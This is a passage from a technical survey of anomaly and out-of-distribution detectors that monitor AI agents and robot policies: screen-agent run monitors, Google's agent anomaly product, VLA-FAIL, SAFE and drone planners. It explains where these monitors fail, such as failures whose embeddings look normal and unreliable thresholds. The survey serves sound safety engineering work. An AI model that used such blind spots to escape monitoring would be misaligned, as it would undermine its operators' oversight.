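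A detector for whole runs should also have to beat a simple count of steps. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests of customer-service agents, distance alone detected failed runs with an AUROC of 78.7%, and the number of steps alone reached 71.6%. They scored each run by its highest step distance, which tends to be higher in longer runs. After they removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC for distance fell to 67.9%. For failures without any tool error, which are the hardest to notice, it was 62.4%. Failed runs of screen agents are also much longer, so the same comparison would be useful for them.

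### Monitors in use

There seems to be no public account of a deployed screen agent that uses embedding distance to decide whether to continue. The closest product is probably Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which is in private preview and monitors agents that call software tools. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, the product first scans records of agent activity for statistical outliers, such as an unusual number of repeated calls. A language model then reviews the flagged sessions and explains what looks wrong.

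The product's description doesn't mention distances between embeddings, so the product is not evidence that they work. The product also runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down. An application can use the product's findings to block later actions, but the action that caused the alarm may already have happened. GEM makes its decision before each action, which adds 0.05 seconds but is worthwhile if the next click could reset a phone.

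## Whether distance rises before a robot fails

Robots provide the most direct test of whether distance warns of errors before they occur, because a robot's mistake usually takes several seconds to develop. For example, a gripper may approach a cup at a bad angle, touch it and knock it over. Researchers can record the distance score throughout the run and check whether it rises before the mistake. Tests on screen agents provide little evidence about early warning, because a wrong click happens instantly.

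### Three events in a run

In a failed run, the input may become unfamiliar and the score may cross the threshold. Suppose someone moves a cup 2 seconds into a run, the score crosses the threshold at 5 seconds, and the gripper misses the cup at 9 seconds. The detector takes 3 seconds to react and gives 4 seconds of warning. If the arm needs 1 second to stop, 3 seconds remain to decide what to do.

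Suppose the score crosses the threshold only at 12 seconds. The alarm is 3 seconds too late, but the robot may keep reaching for the cup until the run ends at 30 seconds. If a study measures alarm times against the end of the run, this alarm would count as 18 seconds early.

A robot can succeed on unfamiliar inputs. One that has only stacked green and blue blocks may stack yellow ones without difficulty. A robot can also fail while every camera image resembles its training data, for example by misjudging its grip by a few millimetres or putting the wrong cup in the target location.

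Failure can also cause the unfamiliarity. Robots usually learn from demonstrations of successful runs, so a cup lying on its side is unfamiliar to them. A detector that reacts only after the failure can separate failed runs from successful ones very well and still give no warning. In one failed run from *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for vision-language-action models, the embeddings entered the region where failures cluster only once the robot had dropped a pot.

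### How VLA-FAIL works

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built a detector that needs no recorded failures. It combines a distance score with a check on whether the robot keeps changing its plans. They tested it on two vision-language-action models, X-VLA with 0.9 billion parameters and π0.5 with 3.6 billion.

Both models predict a plan of the next 20 or 30 movements, and their last layer has a separate 1,024-feature embedding for each movement.

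1. These models start from random noise and refine it into a plan, so their embeddings depend on the noise as well as on the input. The detector draws one noise sample, keeps it for good, and reads the embeddings at the first refinement step. Any difference between two scores then comes from the images, the instruction or the position of the arm.
2. The operator runs the training demonstrations through the model once and computes a mean and a covariance matrix for each position in the plan.
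3. During a run, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance at each position and takes the highest as the score.

The second signal measures how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap. With π0.5, the robot usually carries out the first 10 of 20 planned movements before making a new plan, so the last 10 movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first 10 of the new one. The detector averages the gap between the two sets of gripper positions and divides it by how far the gripper moves in that period, because a gap of 1 cm matters more in slow, precise work.

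A robot can have a good reason to change its plan once, so the detector smooths this second score, giving each new value a weight of 10% and the previous smoothed value 90%. If the disagreement jumps to a higher level and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven new plans to cover half the jump, a delay that the distance score doesn't have.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score crosses its own conformal threshold. It added 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 milliseconds and 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77 milliseconds.

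### One measure for accuracy and delay

Seligmann and colleagues measure delay together with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because a detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run has no delay but is useless. For each failed run, they record when the first alarm came as a fraction of the run's length, and count a missed failure as 1. If alarms come at 0.2 and 0.5 in two runs and the detector misses a third failure, the average is 0.57. They compute this average at every useful threshold, plot it against precision, and take the area under the curve, where lower is better.

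The area covers only precisions from the share of failed runs up to 100%, because a detector that raises an alarm on every run already has a precision equal to that share. The largest possible area is therefore the share of successful runs, so areas from different tasks are not comparable. For X-VLA's distance score, the area was 0.08 on a task with 21% successful runs and 0.19 on one with 71%. Dividing each area by its maximum gives average alarm times of 0.38 and 0.27, so the alarms came earlier on the second task even though its area was larger.

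The measure doesn't require anyone to mark the moment of failure, which Seligmann and colleagues argue is arbitrary when a robot can try again. Without that moment, the measure can't show whether an alarm came just before the mistake or just after it.

### Results on six real tasks

The tests used six tasks on a real robot arm:

- **Blocks:** stacking one small block on another.
- **Drawer:** putting all the red cubes in a drawer and closing it.
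- **Cups:** stacking one cup inside a larger one.
- **Kitchen:** moving a toy carrot from a pan to a pot, among other steps.
- **Stack T:** standing two T-shaped objects on top of each other.
- **Mixer:** putting the cup named in the instruction into a toy mixer.

Each model typically did about 80 runs per task, though the number ranged from 62 to 235. Roughly 30 to 50 of these had unfamiliar layouts, such as extra objects or cups in new places, but the robot could have completed the task in every one. All runs lasted the full time even if the robot finished early, so a detector couldn't recognise failures by the length of the run.

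The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all possible shares of failures caught. Random guessing would score the share of runs that failed, so the same score can mean different things on tasks with different failure rates.

| Task | X-VLA: guessing | Distance | Plan disagreement | π0.5: guessing | Distance | Plan disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
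| Blocks | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Drawer | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Cups | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stack T | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Distance always beat guessing, but plan disagreement did better than distance in seven of the 12 comparisons and worse in three. Plan disagreement worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements, as on Blocks. Distance tended to work better when the robot kept repeating the same action or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene. In those cases, successive plans agree with each other even if they are bad.

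Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, but their averages over the six tasks don't fully support this. Plan disagreement alone does as well as the combination for X-VLA, at about 0.94, and better for π0.5, at 0.83 against 0.77.

A good area also didn't guarantee a useful threshold. With thresholds set from 20 successful runs and a 5% target for false alarms, X-VLA's distance score caught 96% of failures on Drawer but only 7% on Blocks. π0.5's distance score caught 3% on Blocks and 1% on Kitchen. With so few calibration runs, one unusual run can raise the threshold a lot. The combined detector instead raised too many false alarms on Drawer with π0.5, flagging a third of successful runs.

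### Simulation, ablations and limitations

The simulated test, LIBERO-Plus, had about 9,600 runs per model, with changes to things like objects and layouts. For X-VLA, distance was less accurate than plan disagreement (0.87 against 0.96) but raised alarms earlier, with a detection-time area of 0.20 against 0.27. Combining the two lowered the area to 0.18, which is the best evidence that adding distance makes alarms earlier. For π0.5, distance was less accurate than plan disagreement (0.64 against 0.75) and raised alarms later (0.52 against 0.46).

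The contrast was the same with thresholds set from 100 calibration runs. Distance detected every X-VLA failure in all four groups of simulated tasks, but only 20% to 44% of π0.5's. Nobody has explained why the two models differ. As with GEM on screen agents, an operator can't assume that a detector that works on one model will work on another.

Using a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position in the plan helped. When all positions shared one mean and covariance matrix, the area under the precision-recall curve for X-VLA fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on Kitchen and from 0.90 to 0.86 on Drawer. Two neural networks trained to recognise familiar embeddings did about as well as Mahalanobis distance on average but took more than twice as long to prepare.

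The evidence for the fixed noise sample is less direct, because Seligmann and colleagues tested it with one of those neural networks and report no such test for Mahalanobis distance. The network's area for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when the noise was random instead of fixed. The choice of sample can matter too, so an operator should try several before settling on one. On Kitchen with π0.5, three samples gave an average of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82.

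VLA-FAIL misses failures in which both the embeddings and the plans look normal, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores part of the instruction. It also needs the model's fine-tuning data, which the developer may not release.

### Detectors that learn from failures

*SAFE* instead trains a small neural network to detect failures, using the robot model's embeddings from successful and failed runs. During training, *SAFE* treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the time before anything went wrong.

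*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a source of error. Its detector is also trained on labels that show only whether each run failed, but training pushes only the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. Training then treats the sharpest rise in the score as the probable start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

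Both studies compare their detectors with distance scores that subtract the distance to failed runs from the distance to successful ones. For example, if two embeddings are both 10 from the successful runs, one that is 12 from the failed runs scores −2, and one that is 4 from them scores 6. A detector without failure data would measure only the distance to successful runs, so it would give both embeddings the same score.

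The table compares this two-sided Mahalanobis distance with the better version of *SAFE* and with the Hide-and-Seek detector. New tasks are those the detector had no runs from. The first row gives AUROC. The others give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing scores 50% on both measures.

| Test | Distance, known tasks | Learned, known tasks | Distance, new tasks | Learned, new tasks |
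|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, average of simulations | 80.3% | 81.4% | 67.5% | 78.0% |
| Park and colleagues, real robot, cubes | 68.3% | 96.6% | 68.1% | 91.4% |
| Park and colleagues, real robot, kitchen | 77.9% | 96.8% | 63.0% | 97.2% |

*SAFE* gained almost nothing over distance on known tasks, and its advantage appeared only on new ones. Park and colleagues found much larger gains on a real robot. The choice of distance also matters here. Using cosine distance to the nearest stored examples raised the *SAFE* baseline on new tasks from 67.5% to 73.9%. In one of Park and colleagues' simulations, the same kind of distance reached 70.4% on new tasks, close to their own detector's 71.3%.

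The AUROC for *SAFE* uses the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm after the failure counts as much as one before it. Both studies also plot average alarm times against the average time of failure. People marked the failure times for *SAFE*, and a language model marked them for Hide-and-Seek. *SAFE* describes its alarms as potentially early, and Park and colleagues place theirs near the start of the failure. However, an early average can hide late alarms. If two runs both fail at 7 seconds and the alarms come at 2 and 10 seconds, the average alarm is 1 second early, even though the alarm at 10 seconds came too late to help.

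### Counting the alarms that came in time

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the timing of alarms run by run. They used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to mark the earliest moment in the video of each failed run when the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over. An alarm counted only if it came at or before that moment.

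Their detector is a small network that takes the robot model's internal embeddings as input, in sequence. They trained it on successful runs and on failed runs only up to the moment of failure. In one simulated test on known tasks, its score for early detection was 67.9%. The score fell to 24.1% when they instead labelled only the last 2.4 seconds before the failure and everything after it as failure. A detector that learns what failed runs look like can thus be poor at recognising runs that are about to fail.

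The next table compares this detector with the two-sided Mahalanobis distance. Each score is the share of failures the detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that caught failures in time only as often as it raised false alarms would score 20%. LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-X are simulated, and GR00T is a robot model from NVIDIA.

| Test | Distance, known tasks | Learned, known tasks | Distance, new tasks | Learned, new tasks |
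|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 85.7% | 75.1% | 40.2% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.7% | 70.5% | 29.2% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 69.6% | 67.9% | 30.6% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.4% | 67.0% | 22.3% | 47.0% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 71.2% | 67.8% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 43.0% | 47.6% | 19.6% | 25.8% |

On known tasks, distance warned in time about as often as the learned detector, with averages of 67.4% and 66.0%. This is good evidence that distance can rise before a robot fails, at least when the detector has examples of success and failure on the same task. On new tasks the average for distance fell to 26.3%, and on new skills and on the real robot it was no better than guessing.

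The learned detector kept more of its ability on new tasks, but it scored 25.8% on the real robot, which is only slightly better than guessing. That score is also noisy, because each test had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration. A version of *SAFE* scored 25.1% on the real robot, and it overtook the learned detector when Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure time 1 second later.

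They also set thresholds to meet two targets at once, one for false alarms and one for failures caught in time. If the calibration data can't support both, the method gives no threshold. With targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, this happened in half of the LIBERO-X tests. In the other half, the detector caught 58% of failures in time on known tasks, with 10% false alarms, and 37% on new tasks, with 16% false alarms. An ordinary conformal threshold with the same 20% false-alarm target gave false alarms in 37% of successful runs on new tasks.

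### What failures cost to collect

Labelling cost Podolinsky and colleagues about one cent per failed run. Producing the failures costs more, especially if a failed run can break something. *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 real tasks, or 780 runs in all. If a robot fails in 10% of its runs, collecting 30 failures takes about 300 runs per task. *SAFE* left out one simulated task on which the robot succeeded 98% of the time, where collecting 30 failures would have taken about 1,500 runs.

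An operator can produce failures faster by making the task harder. Podolinsky and colleagues did this by blocking part of the camera's view in half of their LIBERO-10 runs. But a detector trained on these failures may learn to recognise the blocked view instead of the robot's mistake.

It is hard to tell how much the recorded failures themselves help, because the distance baselines in these comparisons use them too. The gaps in the tables show the benefit of a learned detector over distance with the same data. Seligmann and colleagues did not test VLA-FAIL against a detector trained on failures. An operator who already has recordings of failures from normal use should try a learned detector. If an operator has none, it makes sense to start with distance and plan disagreement and save every failed run for later.

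### A fast check followed by a slow one

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use distance only to determine when a slower model should analyze an unfamiliar scene, so their detector doesn't have to judge whether the scene is dangerous.

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, such as a bicycle tyre on the ground.
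2. A small language model embeds the description. The detector finds the most similar stored description from normal operation and raises an alarm if even that one is too different.
3. After an alarm, a large language model judges whether the robot can continue or should choose one of several safe alternatives, such as landing in a field.
4. While the large model works, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach all the alternatives on offer. A drone usually slows down as a result.

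The fast check runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. The slow check handles unfamiliar scenes that are harmless. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a safe alternative in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

In 500 simulated drone flights, the planner that kept the alternatives open always got the drone to the safe place that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's response time succeeded 23% of the time, and one that searched for an escape route only after the danger was known succeeded 15%.

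In these flights, the large model was assumed to answer within 1.5 seconds. In timing tests for the real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would cover about 4 metres in the assumed time, 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. The planner's guarantee holds only if the operator allows for the longest delay, and a drone close to an obstacle may not have that much room.

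The embedding also can't represent anything the object detector leaves out of the text description. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares image embeddings directly, using simulated driving scenes. Its best version cuts out each object in the image, averages the DINOv2 embeddings within it, and compares the average with those of objects from normal drives.

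It detected 44% of anomalies with 17% false alarms, compared with 33% and 3% for GPT-4o. It caught 54% of traffic lights carried by a truck, its best result, but only 17% of stop signs on billboards. A simpler version without the cut-out objects sometimes flagged an unusual vehicle but overlooked the traffic lights it was carrying, so it seems to have responded more to new-looking objects than to strange combinations. The study scored single images and did not measure how long before a possible accident the alarm came.

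### Warning time in seconds

None of the robot-arm studies reports a typical warning time in seconds among its main results. Podolinsky and colleagues come closest, but they count an alarm as early even if it occurs in the same step as the failure. A step lasts 0.12 seconds on their real robot and 0.4 seconds in LIBERO-X, so some alarms may leave no time to act. In two demonstrations, they paused the robot after an alarm and moved the gripper towards its target, and the task then succeeded. They did not measure how often this works.

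An operator can measure the warning time with little extra work by marking the moment of failure in each test run's video and subtracting the time of the first alarm. The most useful figure is the share of failures in which the alarm came early enough for the arm to stop, reported with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

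## Unfamiliar inputs that distance cannot detect

A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, but the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different source than the reference set. Li and colleagues argue that these are different questions, and that no change to the distance formula can make them the same. The mismatch causes errors in both directions. A shoe listing from a new seller can have unusual features even though shoes are a known category. The opposite error is usually more dangerous, because an unfamiliar input with ordinary features sets off no alarm. (A robot can also fail on an input that really is familiar, and then there is nothing for the detector to find.)

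An ideal score would compare how probable the input is under the unfamiliar source with how probable it is under the familiar one. The reference set gives information about only the second probability. Li and colleagues use an example with a single normally distributed feature whose standard deviation is 1. Its mean is 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones. Using the feature's value as the score gives an AUROC of 92%. Using the distance from the familiar mean gives only 86%, because −2 and 2 get the same score. But an operator who uses the value itself assumes that unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher values. If their mean were −2, the value would have an AUROC of 8%, and the distance would still have 86%.

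Distance is therefore a sensible choice for someone who knows nothing about the unfamiliar inputs, but it loses accuracy, and it loses more as the number of features grows. Suppose the embedding has 99 more independent features that don't differ between the two sources. The value of the first feature still gives an AUROC of 92%, while the squared distance gives about 58%.

### When the embedding lacks the difference

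Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Fur, for instance, is enough to distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, and the embeddings of the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

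When embeddings overlap like this, the classifier's confidence doesn't help either, because the last layer computes it from the same embedding. Distance scores can also fail when someone deliberately shapes inputs to look familiar.

To estimate how much information is missing in larger models, Li and colleagues used an oracle test.

1. They took two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and computed embeddings for ImageNet photographs and for three unfamiliar collections.
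2. For each model and collection, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar embeddings, using labelled examples of both.
3. They measured the classifier's AUROC on other embeddings from the same two sources.

An operator normally can't train such a classifier, because it needs examples of the inputs the detector is supposed to discover. Even with those examples, it made errors on difficult collections such as ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a hand-checked set of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. Li and colleagues call the gap between the classifier's AUROC and 100% an irreducible error, which no feature-based detector can avoid.

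That conclusion is too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate groups with a flat boundary. In the earlier example, printed and handwritten invoices cluster around (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and an unfamiliar input lies at (0, 0). No flat boundary puts both clusters on one side and the unfamiliar input on the other, but the distance to the nearest prototype separates them. The oracle test therefore gives a strict limit only for linear scores on one layer's features, not for distance scores, which have curved boundaries, or for detectors that use another layer. The test is still informative, because on ImageNet-OOD the linear classifier did better than all six ordinary detectors that Li and colleagues compared it with.

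### When the right distance depends on the unknown input

Irrelevant features can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs even when the embedding contains it. To measure the size of this effect, Li and colleagues computed the principal components, the directions in which data vary most, from familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the best result, and measured the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only.

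This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Their embeddings contained most of the necessary information, but the full distance obscured it. Both the components and their number depended on the unfamiliar data, so the gain shows how much knowing that data would help.

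The selection also failed to transfer to other datasets. With the smaller vision transformer, the best 32 components for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it clearly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. For the vision transformers, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only familiar data, did about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance or worse.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same spread and differ only in their means. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance then depends on how far apart the means are, in units of the spread, but not on the direction of the gap. Given the direction, a detector could ignore variation in all other directions.

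Balachandran also measured the gap on text, documents and images, using 77 numbers that summarise how an embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained on familiar and unfamiliar inputs had an AUROC of 87% to 100% across 19 settings. For most near OOD inputs, the best of three distance detectors scored 2 to 10 points lower, and for CIFAR-10 against house numbers there was almost no gap. The hardest case was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the classifier scored 88.2% and the best distance detector scored 59.5%. Two of the three distance detectors used the ordinary embedding instead of the 77 numbers, so the gap doesn't come only from their lack of labels. Balachandran withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as unfamiliar inputs get closer to familiar ones, because the original measure of closeness was a detection score and the correlation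 almost vanished with an independent measure.

Whether Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance works better depends on the unfamiliar inputs, so an operator can't choose between them from familiar data alone. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, the matrix described the familiar data less accurately, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. Balachandran found gains of up to 8 points from a similar change, though a few settings got slightly worse. In these tests the useful differences lay mostly in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot, which Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. For video, however, Doorenbos and colleagues got useful results from a distance that uses only directions with little variation.

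### Broader pretraining

Li and colleagues also tested whether an encoder that has learned more would solve the problem, using 12 models, from a ResNet-18 to a very large DINOv2 encoder trained on 142 million images. Detection improved. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the classifier's confidence fell from 83.2% with the smallest model to 56.2% with the largest. But the oracle's AUROC with the largest model was still more than 5 points below 100%, and the best of the six ordinary detectors stayed well below the oracle at every size. Choosing the components with knowledge of the unfamiliar data closed much of the gap between that detector and the oracle.

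Pretraining may improve results partly because the pretraining data already included the test classes. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues noticed that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come. This can help an operator, since a broadly trained encoder is more likely to have been trained on whatever objects turn up. But the test result may not hold for objects that were missing from the pretraining data.

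Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked for the same effect in *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, and didn't find it. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection about as much for NINCO classes outside that collection as for those in it. The kind of pretraining mattered a great deal, though. Models pretrained with CLIP and then fine-tuned were among the most accurate classifiers in the study, but they were surprisingly poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

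A detector can also miss an unfamiliar class that the model saw in pretraining. The best detector in that study measured the Mahalanobis distance in the embedding space of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. It accepted as familiar 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which look like the sea lions in those 1,000 classes, and 84% of photographs of donuts, which it confused with bagels. ImageNet-21K has a class for fur seals, and a vision transformer that classifies all of ImageNet-21K recognised 92% of the same fur seal photographs correctly. Either fine-tuning had removed the difference between fur seals and sea lions from the embedding, or the distance gave that difference too little weight.

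Fine-tuning can do this kind of damage. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a nearest-neighbour detector on frozen DINOv2 embeddings did far better than detectors on the other pretrained encoders. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four collections of unfamiliar images.

The argument about missing features is thus strongest for a classifier trained only on the familiar classes. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images, so its training did not specifically favour discarding the difference between cats and dogs. It can still miss differences, as the oracle's remaining errors suggest, but an operator should expect fewer cases like the dogs. The argument about irrelevant features applies to any encoder, because the operator doesn't know which features will matter. A broad encoder may make this problem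 worse, since it represents more differences unrelated to the task.

### Scaled features, combined scores and examples of unfamiliar inputs

Scaling embeddings to equal length improved detection for most of the 44 ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested. Li and colleagues' six detectors didn't include a Mahalanobis distance with this scaling, and including one might have narrowed the gap they found between the best detector and the oracle. But scaling can't help with the dogs, because it adds no information about how they differ from cats.

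Li and colleagues tested a combined score by standardising the Mahalanobis distance and the classifier's confidence and adding them. On Textures, the sum was better than either score alone for some models. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, neither the sum nor ViM, another combined score, had a clear advantage.

Adding a confidence-based score to a distance can cause false alarms on familiar images that show objects from several known classes, because the classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose. Many ImageNet photographs are of this kind. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of about 60%.

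Training a model on some unfamiliar examples helps it detect later inputs that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. In another test, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a large collection of outside images. It became better at detecting most unfamiliar collections, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, a covariate shift that a good classifier should handle.

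### What a detector can learn from familiar examples alone

These experiments leave open whether a better algorithm could solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They consider a set of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar source. Detection is learnable for that set if a single algorithm, given only familiar examples, works for every pair in the following sense: as the number of examples grows, its error gets as close as desired to the lowest its type of model can achieve.

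If the set contains every possible pair, detection isn't learnable, because some pairs overlap, meaning the same input could come from either source. Suppose 20% of familiar inputs and all unfamiliar inputs fall in one region. If 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting inputs in that region misclassifies 1% of all inputs, while flagging them misclassifies 19.8%. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting them misclassifies 50% and flagging them only 10%. The right decision differs between the two cases, but the familiar examples are the same, so no algorithm can learn which case it is in.

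Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection is not learnable for all possible pairs under AUROC either, even though AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

A detector can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, except for one value, and every unfamiliar input is that value. The detector can't single it out because most legitimate values are also missing from the familiar examples. The paper also proves that if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 9% for all non-overlapping pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that never raises an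 alarm.

Detection becomes possible under stronger conditions:

- **A minimum gap.** Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a stored example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the operator can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.
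- **Smooth distributions.** A gap isn't necessary if the sources don't overlap and the probability density of at least one of them changes gradually, within known limits. Only a small share of that source can then lie close to the other.
- **One model that suits every case.** Fang and colleagues also consider a finite number of familiar sources in a bounded space. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single model can do almost as well as possible on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source it might meet.

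These results help explain why distance works well on far OOD inputs but often badly on near OOD inputs, where the sources may overlap. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their conclusion is about guarantees, and a detector can still do well on the inputs a particular system receives.

An operator can rarely check the conditions, because the gap depends on inputs that nobody has collected yet. The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Cats and dogs look different in photographs, but the ResNet-18 in the earlier experiment mapped those photographs to the same region.

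### Test sets that contain familiar classes

Some apparent failures are errors in the test. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet. They excluded unclear images and counted how many of the rest showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Collection | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
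| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as when Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In other images a familiar object appears by chance, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. Removing four overlapping categories from Textures lowered its share of images with familiar objects only to 20.0%.

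Such images limit how low the FPR95 can go. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with familiar objects would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places. These images can also make a better model score worse. In one photograph of a desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and accepted the image with high confidence. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the image, which counted as the correct result.

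On Species, removing the images with familiar objects lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the vision transformer's confidence and by 33.2 points for its Mahalanobis distance, so the original test had understated the advantage of distance. SSB-hard and Textures are among the five collections used to compare 44 ImageNet models, so the average FPR95 in that comparison is probably too high as well.

Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image unfamiliar only if it contains no known object, even in the background. An operator who wants an alarm for every new source would also count images that contain known objects, such as a photo of a hayfield from the Places dataset.

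A similar error can occur when researchers use one class from their own data as the unfamiliar input but forget to remove it from training. Balachandran found this in a test on scanned documents, where the unfamiliar class was memos. The model had trained on memos, and the reference set contained them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the data and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose from 32.6% to 91.1%, and that of the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

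Balachandran turned this into a check for other tests. A test is suspect if a linear classifier separates the two groups with an AUROC of at least 95% while the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance stays below 65%. The rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate errors of this kind and wrongly flagged one of 32 correct tests. It also flagged one of 24 standard pairs of image collections, in which CIFAR-100 is the familiar data and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar data. That pair is very hard because CIFAR-100's detailed classes overlap considerably with CIFAR-10's broad ones, but it doesn't contain the error.

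The operator can tell a faulty test from a hard one by removing the suspected class from the reference set and recomputing the distances, without retraining the model. Across Balachandran's 20 deliberate errors, this raised the AUROC of the better distance from 25–78% to 81–100%.
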